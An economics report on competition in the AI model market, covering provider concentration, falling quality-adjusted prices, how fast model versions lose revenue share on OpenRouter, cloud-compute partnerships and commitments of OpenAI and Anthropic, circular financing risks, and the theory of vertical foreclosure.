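Few organisations can afford to train the foundation models from which the most other models are derived. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the number of leading providers to stay very small. When they wrote, OpenAI was the clear leader, with Google and Anthropic among its challengers.

Vipra and Korinek's main reason was the fixed cost of training. If two providers spend the same amount on training, and one has ten times as many customers, its training cost per customer is a tenth of its rival's. It can therefore make a profit at a price at which the rival would lose money. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could. Vipra and Korinek added that early leaders have an advantage and that talent, data and computing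 power are scarce. They expected one provider, or a handful, to make the most capable models, and intense competition among the makers of weaker ones.

### Who has entered since 2023

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of language-model developers rose from nine to 47, and its count of active models rose from 22 to 453. Many of these developers may have hardly any customers, so the OECD also tracks which models offer the best quality at each price. If the best model at $1 per million tokens scores 60 for quality, it drops out of this group when a rival scores 65 at the same price. The number of developers with models in the group rose from two to eight over three years, and developers typically kept their places for only a few months.

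Most of the newcomers publish open-weight models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 85 developers whose models had appeared on the OpenRouter marketplace by December 2025, and 75 of them made open models. The number with closed models had stayed at ten since April. The number of companies that run other people's models grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later, because anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. Fourteen open models each had at least ten companies competing to run them.

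Much of the evidence on market shares comes from OpenRouter, because it sells access to almost every model and publishes how much customers use each one. A customer can switch models there by changing one line of text. Its buyers are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and about half of the use is for programming. The data exclude large companies that negotiate their own contracts and people who use ChatGPT or another provider's own product. Nagle and Yue (2025) put OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1%. OpenRouter's data therefore show how customers behave when switching is easy, but its market shares don't describe the whole industry.

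### Which prices are falling

Estimates of the fall in prices range from spectacular to none at all, because researchers measure different prices.

| Price | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 | Demirer and colleagues | Down about a thousandfold in two years |
| All models, adjusted for quality | OECD | Down nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or about 50% a year |
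| Models on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality and weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | Down 71% a year |
| Average price paid per token on OpenRouter | Zhang and colleagues | Down 17% a year |
| The same models over time, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | Up about 11% a year |

The last row shows that providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The increase comes mainly from two heavily used models whose makers raised low introductory prices once customers had adopted them. Without weighting by use, the prices of existing models fell by 14% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fall much faster because customers switch to new models that offer more for the same money, which takes business from the makers of older ones.

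Customers have taken much of the gain as better quality. The median token they bought in January 2025 came from a model scoring 0.30 on an index of benchmark results. By the end of the year the score was 0.44, while the average price per token had hardly changed. These figures are from a later version of Demirer and colleagues' study, quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

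### Why the cheapest models haven't won

Customers care about more than benchmark scores and price, or open models would have taken over. In the 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that open models are priced about 90% below comparable closed models. Yet in the earlier version, they report that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue likewise found that closed models dominated even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average.

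Benchmarks may miss qualities that customers notice, such as reliability over a long task. Customers may also worry about privacy or want better support. As Lisk (2026) points out, falling prices alone don't show that models have become interchangeable.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, compares two models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but customers still used Claude more. The comparison is a little unfair because Gemini was only weeks old and Google had at first restricted its use, but Claude's higher usage is hard to explain if all buyers wanted the same thing.

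Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers agree which is better, though some won't pay for it, and horizontally differentiated when buyers disagree about which they prefer at the same price. Horizontal differentiation means that a provider can keep customers who still prefer its model after a rival releases a more capable one.

Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51 on the benchmark index, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. No model led in every field. Concentration was higher within fields than across the whole marketplace. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. In programming, health and marketing it was between 3,000 and 5,000, about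 the level for two or three equal firms. In translation it was close to 8,000, roughly the level when one firm holds 89% of the market and another holds 11%.

Even companies running the same model don't compete on price alone. Demirer and colleagues compared the tokens sold by different hosts of the same open model on the same day. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens sold, a price elasticity of about 1.1. At that rate, a host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and earn only 1% more revenue. A wheat farmer who undercut the market by 10% could sell the entire crop immediately. Differences in speed and reliability may partly explain why customers don't all move to the cheapest host. It is also hard to tell how much the estimate reflects customers' own choices, because many of them let OpenRouter's software choose the host.

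Total demand across the market must respond less to a price cut than a single host's sales do, since some of that host's extra sales come from other hosts. Cheaper tokens therefore shouldn't increase total spending in the short run. They might over several years, because companies take time to find new uses for AI.

### Do customers use several providers?

Multihoming makes it easier for a new leader to emerge, since customers who already buy from two providers can move work between them. Fradkin found that two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, all used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in the coding tools, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shapes Inc relied mainly on cheap, fast models from Google and Meta.

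These figures combine all of an app's users. If half of them choose Claude and half choose Gemini, the app uses two providers even though each person uses only one.

Demirer and colleagues observed individual companies in data from Microsoft's Azure, which two of them could access as Microsoft employees. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of those companies still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting, though a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of the work.

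The Azure data could overstate or understate multihoming between providers. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a company with two models often bought both from OpenAI. But a company that used OpenAI's models through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only one provider. The data also end in June 2025, before Azure began selling Anthropic's models.

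### How fast customers abandon a model

The most detailed evidence on turnover comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose study of how quickly models lose revenue appeared on 2 December 2026. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from 437 archived copies of its website and, for recent months, its own data feed. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of weights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count separately. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying tokens sold by the listed price.

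The typical leading version, meaning one among the most capable 10% on sale when it launched, lost half of its share of revenue in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and about 96% in a year. These periods start four weeks after launch because new models take a few weeks to gain customers. The model's weights didn't change over that time, so it could still do everything it could do at launch.

A version's share on OpenRouter could fall sharply without its revenue falling much, because OpenRouter was growing extremely fast. Suppose a version has 10% of a market worth $1 million a week, or $100,000. If the market grows twelvefold in a year and the version's share falls to 0.8%, it still earns $96,000 a week. Similarly, the typical leading version that was still on sale after a year had lost only 8% of its revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenues grew much more slowly than OpenRouter's.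 In a market growing at their pace, the same fall in share would have reduced that version's revenue by 67% to 78%.

The speed also depended on the work.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a leading version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
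| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decline |

Zhang and colleagues explain most of these differences by how much customers in each field value a more capable model. Their formula for the yearly rate of decline is:

rate = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's market share, and g is how much the best available models improve in a year. Across all uses, θ was 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another attracts about 15 times as many tokens at the same price. With g at 1.03 standard deviations and s at 1.6%, the rate is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78. The share left after a year is e^(−2.78), or 6%. The formula matched the measured decline across 12 uses fairly well on average, but it failed for translation, where it predicted a clear fall.

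### Who takes the lost customers?

To find out which models gained the share that leading versions lost, Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline versions that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices hadn't changed. They assumed that these versions were becoming neither more nor less attractive, so a fall in their combined share would mean that the alternatives had improved. The researchers could then divide the loss among the models that gained.

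Newer models from rival developers accounted for 84% of the decline in a leading version's first year, and newer models from the same developer accounted for 14%. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none. The estimate for rivals is based on only 28 versions and has a wide margin of error, but even the low end is 63%. If customers tend to stay with a developer when they upgrade, the developer's own new models account for about a third of the decline, though rivals still account for a larger share.

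Fradkin's evidence appears to conflict with this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of rival models didn't visibly change. The release of Gemini 2.0 Flash had no visible effect on other models. Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the conflict. Fradkin counted tokens over a few weeks, while Zhang and colleagues followed shares for a year. In a growing market, a new model can reduce every rival's share without reducing the number of tokens they sell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also unusual in that it once had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

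Zhang and colleagues found that in 277 apps, models lost share inside each app almost as fast as on the whole marketplace. This suggests that the losses came mainly from developers switching models rather than from the decline of particular apps. A leading new model typically became one of an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. The low level of multihoming on Azure is therefore less of an obstacle to newcomers than it seems, at least among app developers, because a customer can rely on one model at a time and still replace it several times a year.

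### Why the same developers stay ahead

The leading companies have changed less often than the leading models. Three developers each had more than 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter throughout the year to May 2026. In a typical week, the ten best-selling model versions accounted for 88% of paid revenue. Anthropic earned the most in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues compared, and its share ranged from a third to two thirds.

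Demirer and colleagues describe a far less stable market, in which Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. They measured leadership in tokens, however, and a cheap model can lead in tokens while earning little. A provider that sells 10 billion tokens at $3 per million takes in $30,000, twice as much as one that sells 30 billion at 50 cents per million. Low prices drew heavy use to Google's Gemini Flash models and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Revenue is a better measure of who can afford to train the next model.

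A developer keeps its lead by replacing its own models, reusing much of the work behind the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long this accumulated ability lasts from 47 releases that greatly improved a developer's position relative to the leading group. Rivals closed roughly 40% to 50% of such a lead in a year, while a single model version loses 96% of its revenue share in that time. The estimate for rivals is rough and could be much too high or too low. But the developers' share of revenue didn't measurably decline in the year after the release, which also suggests that a company's advantage lasts longer than its model's.

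A leading developer loses its advantage quickly if it stops releasing models. For a developer with 27% of the market that releases nothing while its rivals keep improving, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a rate of decline of 2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03, or about 2.06. The developer would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

The need to keep releasing new models may keep newcomers out. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a gross margin of 60%, a version must reach annualised revenue of about 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within roughly a month of launch to pay for itself. A version that cost $500 million would need annualised revenue of at least $1.3 billion by then. An established provider can spread its costs over a series of related models, but a newcomer has to raise money for its second and third models before it knows whether the first will pay for itself.

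Vipra and Korinek were therefore right that the top of the market would have few firms, but the economies of scale they described haven't produced a single winner. Providers have to pay for training again every few months, rather than paying once and then serving an ever larger market, and each time their rivals get a new chance to overtake them. OpenAI's early lead didn't carry over to OpenRouter, but OpenRouter's data leave out ChatGPT, so they don't show whether OpenAI lost its lead overall.

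Their prediction of intense competition behind the leaders has held up well. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's rankings, found that leadership among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026. Models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent, and new ones from DeepSeek, then changed the order again. The gap in capability between the best model and the best open model also shrank by about half between early 2024 and May 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. If it continues to shrink, the leading developers will have to improve faster to keep the same customers.

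### Is the race wasteful?

Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of what providers spend on new versions of their models replaces ability that rivals have made obsolete. Companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, but a provider that did the same with a model would greatly overstate its early profits.

Such spending could be excessive, because part of a provider's reward for a better model is profit taken from its rivals, which is no gain to the industry. But customers also benefit by more than they pay, which means that providers have too little reason to improve their models. Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects with this ratio:

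profit taken from rivals ÷ customers' unpaid benefit = (1 − s₀ − s) ÷ (1 − s)

The developer's share, s, is 27%, and the share of free models and others outside the main paid group, s₀, is 19%. The ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74, so the benefit to customers is larger and providers invest too little.

This result depends mostly on its assumptions. The formula gives a ratio below one whenever customers have any outside option, however wasteful the race really is. Zhang and colleagues also tried other estimates of how customers respond to price and reached the same conclusion for every margin up to 80%. But all these calculations leave out benefits and harms to anyone except providers and their customers, and the main one assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response.

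### What large companies may do differently

Large companies buy far more AI than the developers on OpenRouter. Azure alone processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as Demirer and colleagues reported for OpenRouter in nearly the whole year. Public evidence on which providers these companies choose is much scarcer, and the OECD notes that market shares are difficult to obtain. *The Inference Bottleneck* named three main providers to businesses, as small a group as the leaders on OpenRouter, but its list does not show how often their order changes.

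Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly, because they have to test a new model in their own systems before relying on it. A bank that has spent six months approving a model for customer complaints is unlikely to replace it after nine weeks, as the developer of a coding tool might. People who use a provider's own chatbot probably switch at least as fast as developers on OpenRouter, since the provider usually changes the default model for them. But they are switching between one company's models, so this is little evidence of whether they would leave for a competitor.

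Slower switching would help providers that already have customers. If large companies take a year to move, a provider that falls behind has time to release two or three new models before it loses much revenue. A rival with a better model would have to stay ahead for most of that year to win those customers, and by the OECD's measure few developers have led for more than a few months.

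## What power do cloud companies have over model developers?

A provider that has to release a better model every few months needs computing capacity to train each one and to answer customers' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also invest in and compete with them. The cloud companies' power over the two developers depends on how easily the developers could get capacity elsewhere and how much the cloud companies need the developers' business.

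### Why so few firms supply the computing

In 2023, according to the OECD, the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI. Both figures are inexact measures of AI computing, because the cloud market includes ordinary work such as running websites and payrolls, and the GPU market excludes other AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing units and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic alone was using more than a million Trainium2 chips by April 2026, so Nvidia's share of GPUs overstates its share of AI computing.

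High fixed costs favour large cloud companies. Suppose a data centre and its chips cost $10 billion and last five years, which works out at $2 billion a year. Leaving electricity aside, each hour of computing that customers use costs half as much to provide when the machines are busy 90% of the time as when they are busy 45% of the time. A company with thousands of customers can keep its machines busier because different customers, such as banks and games companies, may need them at different hours. It can also sell AI computing to businesses that already store their data with it and would find moving expensive.

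Few newcomers could match established firms' capital investment. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026.

Even a firm that can afford computing capacity has to wait for it. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity, and expected the first of it in 2027. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and by the OECD's conversion a gigawatt would supply about 800,000 American homes. A newcomer that starts building a data centre during a shortage may not finish before established companies' new data centres end the shortage. New chip designs also take years, factories can't raise output quickly, and programmers have to rework software written for one maker's chips before it runs well on another's.

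### How a partnership works

In the usual partnership, a cloud company buys shares in a developer, often in instalments, and the developer promises to spend a large sum on that company's computing services. The cloud company may also gain a share of the developer's revenue, access to its technology, or the right to resell its models.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model developer, and the developer spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The $10 billion comes back as sales, so the cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. The developer gets computing it might not otherwise have afforded, but it gives up part of its future profit and can't spend the money with a cheaper supplier.

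The contracts are mostly secret. The best public account of them is a January 2025 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had ordered the companies to provide information on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received substantial shareholdings and certain rights to revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, and to be the exclusive supplier or seller. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. They also shared with their partner intellectual property and technical and financial information that outsiders couldn't see.

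FTC staff saw a risk that the partnerships could make computing and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it harder for a developer to leave its cloud partner, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about firms they compete with. The staff report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, and some of the terms it described have since changed.

### How OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity

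Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI dates from 2019. In October 2025, Microsoft announced an agreement under which it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity.

Several other terms were to last until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. The companies replaced most of these terms in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

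| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers can buy OpenAI's models through an API | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Where new OpenAI products appear first | Not stated | Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, non-exclusive |
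| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The companies haven't published the percentage, but a source told CNBC that it was 20%, according to Quartz (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $2 billion on every $10 billion of covered revenue until it reached the cap. Microsoft can therefore profit even when OpenAI's customers buy through another cloud. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI for the OpenAI products it resells through its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

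OpenAI had already been loosening the arrangement. It had agreed to run some services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft. In February 2026 Amazon became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that OpenAI's new funding and partners hadn't changed the October terms. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, and its exclusivity ended within about two months.

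By then Microsoft had built data centres for OpenAI and had a lot of revenue to lose, so it couldn't easily threaten to cut OpenAI off. OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total, according to Bishop (2026), *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, which cites the company's quarterly filing. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

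### Anthropic's three cloud suppliers

Anthropic has long bought from several cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in it, and in April 2026 it said that Claude was the only leading model available on all three clouds. Its largest commitments became public when it prepared to list on the stock market. The minimum payments below come from its amended filing, as reported in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

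| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Minimum Anthropic must pay | Computing announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion in April 2026, and $30 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets | $121.3 billion | Several gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 |
| Amazon | $8 billion before April 2026, $5 billion then, and up to $20 billion later | $110.0 billion | Up to five gigawatts, with Amazon's own chips |
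| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | $44.9 billion | Azure capacity with Nvidia's chips |

Google's investment terms are from Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), and the others are from Anthropic's announcements. The commitment to Microsoft has grown since November 2025, when Anthropic promised $30 billion and said it would contract for up to a gigawatt of further capacity.

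Anthropic owes the full $276.2 billion even if demand falls and it doesn't use the computing, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver that computing. If Google finishes a data centre late, Anthropic pays later but has less computing for its customers in the meantime.

Anthropic has committed to minimum payments to three cloud companies, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that pace, the minimum payments equal about four years of revenue, although Anthropic will make them over a longer period. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

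A leading model version typically loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter in 12 weeks, while Anthropic's commitment to Amazon lasts ten years. Anthropic can honour that commitment only if a long series of future models succeeds.

### Dependence, or a division of labour?

These terms fit the FTC staff's worries about dependence. A developer that owes a cloud company more than $100 billion can't punish it by taking its existing business elsewhere. The cloud company also learns in advance how much computing the developer expects to need, which is useful if it trains competing models. Google is in this position with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI.

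Defenders of the partnerships see them as an efficient division of labour. Cloud companies are good at raising money and running data centres, and developers are good at research. A partnership lets a young company train a leading model without first spending years building data centres, and raise money more cheaply. Most of the partnerships are also non-exclusive. If Amazon treats Anthropic badly, Google and Microsoft can offer it better terms, so each cloud company has a reason to treat it well. On this view, competition authorities have little reason to intervene, though some have investigated partnerships as possible mergers.

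Events since the FTC report mostly support the defenders on exclusivity. Cloud companies are competing hard for developers' business, so they can't dictate all the terms. OpenAI gained the right to sell on any cloud, and Amazon now has similar deals with both leading independent developers. GeekWire described Amazon as using the same strategy twice, with about $100 billion of cloud spending promised in each deal.

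OpenAI and Anthropic are the two independent developers with the most bargaining power. OpenAI accepted exclusivity when it was small and got out of it after becoming one of Microsoft's biggest sources of revenue. A developer with little revenue might still have to accept an exclusive contract, though there is very little public evidence about such firms. Cloud companies could also compete fiercely for the two leaders while leaving less computing capacity for other developers.

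### What several clouds or private data centres change

Using several clouds mainly limits what any one of them can charge a developer. Suppose a developer runs all its work on one cloud, and moving to a rival would cost $2 billion in rewritten software and lost time. The current cloud company could charge nearly $2 billion more than the rival before the developer had a reason to leave. If the developer already runs its models on both clouds, it can place its next order with the cheaper one at little extra cost.

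The flexibility to use different chips is expensive to maintain, because Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips work differently and engineers have to adapt the software to each. Anthropic nevertheless spreads its work across all three. This flexibility also protects a developer only on orders it hasn't yet placed, because it must still pay the minimums in its existing contracts. Its leverage therefore depends more on how fast its computing budget is growing than on how large that budget is.

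New suppliers also help. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract, disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Anthropic can cancel the contract, so it takes on less financial risk than it would with a guaranteed minimum payment. But SpaceX can cancel too, and it became a closer competitor to Anthropic when it bought the coding tool Cursor.

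Anthropic also plans to spend $50 billion on infrastructure with Fluidstack, a data-centre company, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact*. That is less than a fifth of its minimum payments to the three cloud companies. A developer with its own data centres is less dependent on cloud companies, because it no longer pays their profit margin or has to reveal its plans to a rival. But it still has to buy chips from Nvidia or another maker, find electricity, and bear the whole loss if the machines stand idle, so it becomes more dependent on chipmakers and lenders.

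### When computing is scarce

Having several suppliers gives a developer little protection if none of them has spare capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic said its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that the growth had strained its infrastructure. Its service became slower and less reliable at busy times. The new agreement with Amazon promised substantial capacity within three months. A developer in that position can't wait years for a data centre of its own, so a cloud company with spare machines can demand very favourable terms.

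OpenAI used the shortage to criticise Anthropic, claiming that its competitor had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing, according to GeekWire. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, because it had signed its own $100 billion cloud deal with Amazon two months before Anthropic did. Such contracts can help developers in a shortage, because a guaranteed payment also reserves them a place in the queue for computing.

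In a rare public example of rationing, Google began limiting Meta's use of Gemini models in about March 2026 because Meta wanted more capacity than Google could supply. 袁心玥 (2026), in *AI大厂，正在互相设防*, retells this from reports by the Financial Times and Reuters. The shortage delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Other Google customers also got less capacity than they wanted but were less affected.

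Suppose Google has 100 units of computing, its own products need 60, and outside customers want 70. It could raise the price for all outside customers until they wanted only 40. If it keeps its price and rations the 40 units, it can choose which customers get less than they want, and these may include a competitor. Google could also give its own products less, but it would have to weigh losing sales of Gemini capacity against damaging its search engine or office software.

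There is no good evidence that Google singled out Meta to hurt it. Meta's order was unusually large, other customers faced limits too, and computing capacity was scarce. Morgan Stanley estimated that memory chip prices had risen about sixfold in a year. But a customer in Meta's position can't easily check how its supplier divided the capacity, so it may struggle to tell whether a shortage is real or a pretext for limiting its supply.

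The Meta case is also about access to a finished model, whereas Anthropic rents machines to run its own models. Anthropic's contracts with Google probably give it more protection than Meta had. Both companies still depend on a supplier that needs the same chips for its own products.

### When investors are also suppliers

Economists and financial journalists call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier. In the earlier example, the cloud company recorded $10 billion of sales that it had funded itself. If shareholders and lenders treat those sales as proof of demand, the cloud company can borrow more cheaply, build more data centres and invest in the developer again. If the developer's customers then spend less than expected, the cloud company's sales to the developer and the value of its stake in the developer can fall together.

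In November, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought this made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that Britain's financial system had been resilient.

Much of the money comes from lenders. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That was about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also put these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing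 debt and is not an estimate of losses, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

Circular funding covers only part of what Anthropic owes under its contracts. The new investments that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced since November 2025 come to at most $70 billion, about a quarter of the $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay them. The rest must come from customers and other investors. Anthropic is in a good position to start paying. By Mowshowitz's account it had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive.

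The timing of the payments still favours the cloud companies. Google's last $30 billion arrives only if Anthropic meets its targets, but Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if it misses them. It could lose expected funding just when its sales were disappointing. The cloud companies would be in trouble too, because they would have borrowed to build data centres for a customer that might not be able to pay. They would probably renegotiate, and might ask for more shares or for the kind of rights that OpenAI has only recently escaped.

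### What cheaper cloud computing did to Chinese industries

A concentrated cloud layer can still make other industries more competitive. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, studied China, where the government relaxed its limits on foreign cloud companies in 2013. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM entered that year through local partners, and the price of cloud computing fell sharply and stayed low.

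The researchers used official records of firms opening and closing across all Chinese industries, and measured concentration with tax data from 2007 to 2016. They compared industries that used cloud computing or AI heavily with those that used them less, before and after the price fell.

| After computing became cheaper | Heavy users of cloud computing | Heavy users of AI |
|---|---|---|
| New firms entering | More | No change |
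| Firms closing | More, especially small ones | Fewer overall, but more among small firms |
| Takeovers | More | Fewer |
| Concentration | Lower | Higher |

Their explanation starts from a simple equation:

profit = revenue − fixed costs − variable costs

Cloud computing turns the fixed cost of servers into a variable one. A start-up that would once have bought $100,000 of servers can rent them for a few hundred dollars a month and stop if the business fails. More people can therefore afford to start a company, and more of them fail.

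AI reduced some costs too, but companies needed data and specialists to use it. Lu and colleagues assume that the cost of acquiring data rises with a firm's size to the power α, where α is less than one. If α is 0.5, a firm 100 times as large as another pays ten times as much for each record, which is a tenth as much relative to its size. A larger firm can also spread its specialists' salaries over more sales. Large firms could therefore make better use of computing when it became cheaper.

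The cloud result is easier to apply today. Prices fell after new suppliers entered, which suggests that competition among cloud companies can help small firms in many other industries. The result doesn't cover cases where a cloud company also invests in its customers or sells competing products.

The AI result is harder to apply, because the data end in 2016, before start-ups could rent a foundation model by the token. Renting turns much of the fixed cost of AI into a variable one, as cloud computing did for servers, so it might encourage entry by downstream developers. Firms that train foundation models still face the large fixed costs that favoured big companies in China.

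## When does it pay a model provider to disadvantage its own customers?

Renting a foundation model makes it cheaper to start a software company, but the company's supplier may also sell a competing product. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to the coding tool Cursor and sells a competing tool, Claude Code. If Anthropic gave Cursor slower service, a form of foreclosure, it might win some of Cursor's customers but would risk losing Cursor's payments. Economists have argued since the 1970s about when foreclosure is profitable.

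### The case against exclusion

Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others in the Chicago School of economics argued that a monopoly supplier of an input can earn all its profit through the input's price, so it gains nothing by excluding the firms that buy the input.

In the earlier example, where users buy 100 − P units at price P and running costs are zero, a provider without rivals earns 2,500 by charging many competing developers 50 per unit. It would earn the same amount if it shut the developers out and sold the product itself. If users will pay 10 more per unit for the developers' version, the provider loses by excluding them, because it could charge them 55 per unit, sell 55 units and earn 3,025.

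*Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) sets out the assumptions behind the argument. The supplier must have a lasting monopoly and be able to charge the full monopoly price, and its customers must need a fixed amount of the input for each unit they sell. None of these assumptions fits AI well, because providers have rivals and a developer facing a higher price can use fewer tokens or send easy work to a cheaper model.

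A customer may also become a rival supplier. Riordan describes a theory in which a newcomer first sells a better product that relies on the incumbent's input, then uses the revenue to develop its own version of the input. The incumbent may refuse to supply the newcomer at first, giving up some sales to protect its monopoly later. A model provider could have the same motive for refusing to supply a developer that is starting to train its own models.

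### Why exclusion can pay anyway

A firm that undercuts its rivals to drive them out loses money at first and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that making rivals' work more expensive can be profitable immediately. A rival with higher costs sells less or charges more, so the dominant firm can raise its own price or take customers even if the rival stays in business. The tactic can also be cheap, and a provider that slows its service to a competitor may even save on computing.

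A supplier can also raise rivals' costs by refusing to sell to them. Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, showed that this can happen even when every firm acts in its own interest. Suppose one of several suppliers merges with a customer and stops selling to that customer's competitors. The remaining suppliers then face less competition and can charge the competitors more. Critics replied that the higher price would tempt the merged firm to start selling to those competitors again. Riordan notes that it could resist by building a reputation for refusing, or by making its input incompatible with rivals' products.

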